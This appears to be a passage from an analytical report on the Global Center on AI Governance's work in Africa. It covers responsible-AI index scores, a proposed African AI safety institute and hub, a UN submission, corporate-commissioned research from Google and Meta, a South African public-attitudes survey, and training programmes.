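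The score draws on three kinds of evidence, which the Center calls pillars. The first is government policy. Researchers record whether a framework exists on a topic, whether it is binding, and whether anyone has acted on it. The second is the work of civil society groups, which can raise the score even when they oppose the government. The third is "enabling conditions", the wider circumstances that help or hinder responsible AI.

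According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, the 39 African countries averaged 22 out of 100, the lowest of any region, compared with 35 worldwide. Only six scored above the world average: Nigeria (45.93), Egypt (41.26), Kenya (39.53), Ghana (38.43), Benin (37.01) and Morocco.

Researchers found 170 cases in which an African country had a framework on one of the topics, and 21% of these frameworks were legally enforceable. Le360's *Africa's AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026) reports fully binding rules for under 5% of African indicators. This figure is lower because Le360 counts every indicator, including the 79.5% for which there is no framework.

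Comparisons with the first edition, from 2024, need care. That edition covered 138 countries and jurisdictions and graded them on human rights, governance and capacities, using evidence about government frameworks, government actions and non-state actors. In the second, the Center replaced those three themes with five, including labour and skills, and trust and safety, and distinguished more sharply between having a policy and implementing it. TechCabal's *Nigeria becomes Africa's highest-ranked country for Responsible AI* reports that Nigeria rose from 80th place to 38th between the two editions. Some of that rise is real, since Nigeria adopted a strategy and a data protection directive in that time, but the new method may also account for some of it. The change in method also matters for the British funder that judges its programme partly by whether countries' scores improve.

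The change is clearer in the number of policies than in the rankings. Adams asked for attention to gender in 2022. Two years later, the Global Center on AI Governance (2024) found frameworks on gender and AI in only 24 countries worldwide. By 2026 there were 55, but only 24 of them showed any sign of implementation.

A published strategy helps a country's score because one document can cover many topics. A government that promises AI lessons in schools, protection for children and support for local languages may have a framework for each without creating any duty that a court could enforce. Nigeria's strategy appeared in September 2025, the last month the Index covers, so researchers could record its promises but hardly any results. Nigeria also received credit in the Index for its data protection law and its programme to train three million people in technical skills, according to Media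 Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria's Progress*.

Evidence of implementation can be misleading because it includes budgets, consultations and training programmes as well as oversight. Running a coding course is much easier than investigating a ministry, and African governments had acted on 65.52% of their frameworks on labour and skills but only 20.45% of those on ethics and sustainability.

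Another scorecard from about the same time put different countries first. *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Onunwa and Shehu, 2025) rated twenty African states in October 2025 on twelve criteria, including funding, legal grounding and monitoring. Egypt and Ethiopia came top because they had strong institutions and visible pilot projects, with Kenya close behind. Ethiopia is not among the six African countries above the Index's world average, and Nigeria, which leads the Index, is not in the scorecard's top three.

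Neither ranking is a good guide to how a government treats people. The Index's researchers documented cases of AI with unacceptable risks in Uganda and in two of Africa's four highest scorers, Kenya and Ghana.

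## Recommendations on rights, data governance and capacity

Adams's shortest statement of what African governments should do is an essay for The Conversation from September 2025. It appeared shortly before digital ministers from the G20, a group of large economies, met in Cape Town. Adams sets out five areas for action:

- **Computing power.** Governments should seek money and partners for regional data centres, share resources across borders, and press foreign providers to disclose who controls access.
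- **Data.** Countries need strong data protection laws. They also need regional "data commons", shared stores of data with common rules for using them.
- **Local languages.** African languages need their own datasets, tests and models, including tools for speech.
- **Skills.** Schools, universities and vocational colleges should teach AI, and public campaigns should explain its benefits and risks.
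- **Safety and governance.** Governments should push for an African AI safety institute, make safety and ethics audits compulsory for high-risk systems, and take part in the bodies that write technical standards.

Computing power, data and skills were already priorities in her 2022 brief. The emphasis on safety is newer.

Adams writes that Africa has less than 1% of the world's data centre capacity, and that only about 5% of Africans with AI skills have enough computing power for advanced research. The Stimson Center puts Africa's share of data centres at 2%, and the continental strategy puts its share of large ones at 1.8%. Those two figures count data centres, while Adams's measures their capacity, so all three can be right if African data centres are smaller than average. The 5% figure is harder to check because the essay doesn't define who has AI skills or how much computing power is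 enough.

More data centres wouldn't automatically help those researchers, because a foreign company could build one in Nairobi and rent all of it to banks. Control over access, which Adams raises, therefore matters as much as the buildings. She notes that Europe has pooled more than US$8 billion for shared supercomputing but doesn't say where Africa would find a comparable sum.

Adams praises the Lacuna Fund, which has helped African researchers build more than 75 open datasets on subjects such as farming and under-served languages, but she objects that much African data is taken without fair compensation. Open datasets don't solve that problem, since the largest AI companies can usually download them too. A data commons would need licences that set terms for commercial use, and someone able to enforce them abroad.

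### The African agenda for AI safety

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), published the month before the essay, argues for the safety institute at much greater length. Adams is the second of 25 authors, so the paper is weaker evidence of her own views than the essay is. Another author works at IDRC, which funds the Observatory.

Segun and colleagues use "AI safety" to mean protection from serious threats that AI poses to people and the environment. The term often refers more narrowly to technical work on keeping advanced AI reliable and under human control. They group the risks into three categories from the International AI Safety Report. The first is malicious use, such as police surveillance, election disinformation, voice-cloning fraud and sexual deepfakes. The second is malfunction, which is more likely in Africa because developers train most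 models on European and American data. The third is wider effects on society, including lost jobs, water shortages near data centres and imported electronic waste.

The evidence is uneven. A strong example is from Ghana, where OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to write comments and articles meant to influence the presidential election. Other examples hardly involve AI, such as a Nigerian request for access to Twitter's systems so that officials could delete posts, and conspiracy theories during Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 and 2020. These show that censorship and rumour were already serious problems, but not how much AI adds to them. The warning that language models are unreliable at mathematics relies on a 2024 study and is out of date.

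The section on jobs is more persuasive. Several English-speaking African countries have spent a decade attracting call centres and other outsourced office work, and an industry association counts almost two million digital workers in Kenya. If a chatbot can answer customers more cheaply, companies in rich countries have less reason to send that work abroad.

Segun and colleagues use the first edition of the Index to show how little governments were doing. Only 11 of 41 African countries, or 26.8%, had any activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI, and the count included work by civil society groups. Even this count may overstate what governments had done. Kenya was the only country with all three kinds of evidence used in the Index, yet the government framework cited is a digital masterplan calling for a future AI strategy. The evidence dates from November 2021 to November 2023,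 before the recent wave of national strategies.

The paper ends with a five-part plan:

1. Base AI rules on human rights, with legal safeguards and a say for the communities affected.
2. Set up an African AI safety institute to test local models, study risks and help regulators.
3. Teach the public about AI through schools, free online courses and campaigns.
4. Build an early warning system for deepfakes and organised disinformation, with benchmarks in at least 25 African languages.
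5. Hold a yearly AU forum on AI safety and security, with an initial mandate of at least ten years.

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks for comparing AI systems, are probably the most practical item on the list. A system that detects incitement in English may miss it in Oromo, and without a test nobody would know how often. But 25 languages are a small share of the continent's total, and Segun and colleagues worry that attention to commercially attractive languages could create new hierarchies. The paper gives no criteria for choosing the 25.

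The early warning system is riskier. It would scan social media, messaging and radio for "incendiary narratives" and alert journalists, community groups and the authorities. The same paper warns that many African leaders don't tolerate opposition and could misuse AI for surveillance. This system would help them do that, and the plan doesn't limit which authorities could see the alerts or what they could do with them. The system would be safer if an independent body ran it rather than a ministry.

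The continental strategy had already called for a yearly safety conference and for an expert group on peace and security, which the AU has since appointed. Segun and colleagues would also have the forum publish an annual report on incidents and negotiate with technology companies on behalf of all 55 member states. Joint negotiation could give small countries leverage they lack alone, if governments that now compete for the same investment agreed on what to ask for.

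The plan has no budget and no specific measures on lost jobs or electronic waste, although the paper discusses both at length. To test the most advanced models, the proposed institute would also need large amounts of computing power, which Africa lacks by the paper's own account.

### The Hub and other follow-up

On 28 September 2025 the Center and the University of Cape Town launched the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, according to UCT News' *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*. Adams leads it with Jonathan Shock, her co-author on the paper. The Hub launched within weeks of the paper, so planning for it had presumably begun before publication.

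IDRC and the UK government fund the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security. IDRC describes it as the twelfth AI4D laboratory in sub-Saharan Africa and the first to specialise in policy and governance. The UK government expects it to train researchers, officials and communities to detect and deal with harm from AI. In one current project, the Hub is working with community organisations to build a register of harms to women and girls. According to *About the Hub*, it also offers fellowships, computing resources and ways for communities to report harm.

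The Hub is a useful start on the proposed institute, but it is much smaller. It is a university laboratory with foreign public funding, and its published role does not include the power to make a company hand over a model for testing.

Others have had similar ideas. allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026) reports that on 27 October 2026 Eswatini's standards authority and AICE Africa, an AI governance organisation, launched a centre to help assess and certify AI systems. The centre has no known link to Adams, and its testing laboratory is still a proposal. One advantage a standards authority has over a university is that governments and companies already use standards when they buy equipment.

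### Requests to the United Nations

The African Observatory on Responsible AI took its demands on rights to the UN before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. It asked for "redlines", limits on AI that no government or company may cross, ideally in a global convention on AI and human rights. It also wanted a global fund for computing power in poorer countries, a way to seek redress when AI causes harm across borders, and procedures for withdrawing tools that don't respect rights. To make the talks fairer, it asked for travel money and public reports on whose input shaped the decisions.

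The submission advises against detailed, prescriptive global rules, but later asks the UN to mandate enforceable minimum standards. These requests are inconsistent unless the standards are few and broad. Enforcement is the harder problem, since the UN can't make a company in California comply without the American government's help.

About 170 states took part, according to the Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory*, and the themes included human rights and access to AI. The co-chairs had not published an official summary when the foundation compiled its entry, so it is too early to credit the submission with any result. The next session is in New York in May 2027.

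### Data regulators, Google and Meta

In 2025 Google commissioned the Global Center on AI Governance to prepare several kinds of help for African data protection authorities:

- A model framework for cooperation across borders. This could help when, for example, a borrower in Ghana complains about a lending app whose owners are in Kenya.
- Model rules for regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials. A regulator lets a company test an AI product on limited terms and watches what happens before wider release.
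- A training toolkit and playbook on accountability, impact assessments, monitoring and the settling of disputes.

The project's title also mentions a white paper on cloud policy. Google sells cloud computing, and it handles personal data in most of the countries whose regulators would use the toolkit. This creates a conflict of interest, because Google is paying to train officials who may have to investigate it.

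According to the Center's project page, the toolkit will help authorities resolve disputes, "especially with multinational companies", and promote responsible AI "without adversarial approaches". The page doesn't name Google, although it names Meta and the Gates Foundation as supporters of other projects.

A small authority could spend its whole budget on one lawsuit against a global company, while mediation might get someone's data deleted within weeks. But companies have less reason to settle if the regulator never fines anyone. We Are Tech Africa's *African Privacy Regulators Target AI and Cybersecurity* reports a declaration in which African data protection authorities called for stricter compliance mechanisms for companies and public bodies. It would be fair to judge the toolkit by whether it teaches officials when to stop negotiating.

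Meta's policy team for Africa, the Middle East and Türkiye commissioned the Global Center on AI Governance's *Toward AI Governance Alignment in Africa, Middle East, and Türkiye (AMET) Region* (2026). The report divides national approaches to AI into four types, which put security, innovation, rights or development first. It recommends "flexible alignment", in which countries keep different political systems but cooperate through common standards. It also recommends regional cloud centres and workable rules for sending data abroad.

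Similar rules across countries would help Meta, which otherwise has to comply with dozens of different sets. They would also help a Kenyan start-up hoping to sell in Uganda, so the benefit to Meta doesn't make the recommendation wrong. The risk is that countries align on whatever the least demanding government will accept.

The Observatory's submission to the UN recommends the Observatory's own work on alignment in these regions as "necessary background", but that passage doesn't mention that Meta commissioned the work. A Meta employee also attended the consultation for the submission, alongside officials, academics and civil society groups. It is reasonable to consult companies, but UN readers should know who paid for the research.

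The Center discloses both commissions in its annual report, though it lists Google and Meta as partners rather than funders. In her message in the report, Adams calls the organisation "independent", and the Center's online magazine has a policy of putting intellectual independence ahead of paid content. Whether the companies could see or change drafts is the main question, and neither her statement nor the policy answers it. The descriptions of the two commissions don't include this information or the sums involved.

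There is no evidence that Google or Meta altered the Center's conclusions, and the descriptions do not show that Adams wrote the work for either company. In the same year, the Center published a critical report on technology, labour and inequality in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa with money from another funder, Luminate. Publishing the contracts' terms on editorial control would take little effort and would resolve much of the doubt.

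### What South Africans know about AI

The Center's best evidence on capacity comes from the 2024/25 round of the South African Social Attitudes Survey, which the HSRC has run since 2003. *Beyond the hype* (Junck, Maliti and colleagues, 2025) draws on 3,095 interviews from that round. Adams is one of its seven authors. Fieldworkers interviewed people in all nine provinces in their preferred official language. The Center's part of the survey had 11 questions, some open-ended.

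According to The Conversation's *One in three South Africans have never heard of AI* (2025), 37% of respondents had never heard of AI and another 36% knew very little about it. Social media was the main source of information, while only 4% had learned about AI through formal education and 2% through work. About 47% thought AI's effects on society were largely positive, and 40% didn't lean either way. Respondents worried about scams and losing their jobs, and wanted humans to supervise AI in care.

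The 47% figure is hard to interpret because The Conversation doesn't specify whether people who had never heard of AI also answered that question. If they did, many respondents were judging something an interviewer had just described to them. If they didn't, the figure applies only to the better-informed part of the country.

A survey by Google and Ipsos found that 70% of South African adults had used an AI chatbot, according to iAfrica, which seems very different from the household survey's result. The difference is probably due to who took part. Creamer Media's *South African online population expresses optimism about AI* reports that an earlier Google survey covered only people who were online, and people without internet access are the least likely to know about AI. Chatbot use has also grown quickly, and someone can use a chatbot without knowing the term "AI". The household survey is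 the better guide for a government planning a public service.

The survey series samples people aged 16 and over in private households, as HSRC's *The South African Public Relationship with Science Survey* (2025) explains for an earlier round, so it misses people in prisons, hostels and care homes. The survey covers South Africa, one of Africa's richer countries, so its results can't represent Chad or Malawi. The Center hopes to repeat the survey elsewhere.

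The results support Adams's call for public education and the Center's warning that consultations on national strategies tend to reach a small elite. Interviews like these could reach people outside that elite, particularly if officials asked about loans, clinics or policing instead of "AI".

### Fifty generative AI projects

The Center has also studied whether generative AI, which produces text, images or speech, helps with development. In 2023 the Gates Foundation launched a programme that gave over US$7.5 million to 50 projects in Africa, Asia and South America, or roughly US$150,000 each. The Center led a network of experts who advised the projects on ethics and gender, then reported on whether the tools were useful and safe, and what stood in the way of using them fairly.

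The Center's annual report lists the questions but not the answers. It covers in more detail a related article in *Nature Computational Science*, which has almost 70 authors and draws on the experience of researchers using these tools. That article found great potential for development goals, but also significant barriers to building fair, locally adapted systems where resources are scarce.

This kind of evidence is good for finding obstacles. A team that has tried to build a health chatbot knows whether the model understood the local language and whether clinics had a reliable connection. The evidence is much weaker on benefits, because researchers have reasons to be hopeful about their own projects and the Center was helping the projects it assessed. Finding out whether a chatbot improves health would require comparing its users with similar people who didn't have it, and following both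 groups long enough to detect a difference.

Small grants also don't show what happens when the money ends. The Observatory told the UN that Africa has a "pilot culture", in which promising tools rarely get past the trial stage. A useful follow-up would count how many of the 50 are still running.

### Courses and the policymakers' network

In its first year the Center started two courses. The course at the University of Cape Town, on ethics and policy, had 20 participants. The course at the University of Pretoria, on human rights, had Meta's support and 50 participants from 20 countries, including data protection commissioners. A third course, on the economics of AI, followed in early 2026 through the University of the Witwatersrand, in partnership with Google.

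The Global Center on AI Governance counted over 100 people trained by the end of the first year, including those who attended shorter workshops. The next annual report gives a figure of over 150, but it is unclear whether that includes the earlier group. More than 1,000 people also registered for a free online course planned for 200. This shows strong demand, but the Center doesn't report how many finished the course, and many people who sign up for free online courses don't finish them.

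The published evidence of the course's results is mostly comments from participants. A Kenyan lawyer planned to use the course in work on AI agents and insurance, and a Gambian development specialist hoped to advise start-ups. Both comments describe plans, and the people quoted were presumably among the more satisfied. Neither annual report identifies a law, an investigation or a purchasing decision that resulted from the course.

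The Center could find out more fairly easily by asking the commissioners who attended in 2024 whether their offices have since opened a case involving AI, and comparing those offices with ones that sent nobody. Even then, some of the difference wouldn't be due to the course, because keen regulators are more likely to apply.

The Africa-Asia AI Policymaker Network has a more direct route to policy because its members are government officials from Rwanda, South Africa, Ghana, Kenya, Uganda, Indonesia and India. The Center has run its secretariat since 2025 with the HSRC and GIZ, the German development agency. At India's AI summit in February 2026, the members held a closed meeting on infrastructure, regulation and safety, and the Center later published a discussion document.

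Closed meetings let officials speak frankly about suppliers and failed projects, which they would rarely do in public. They also make the network's influence hard to judge from outside. Its reported output so far is meetings and documents, with no example of a member changing a rule or contract because of what it learned from another. Comparing the prices and data terms that the same cloud companies offer each government would be a good place to look for one.
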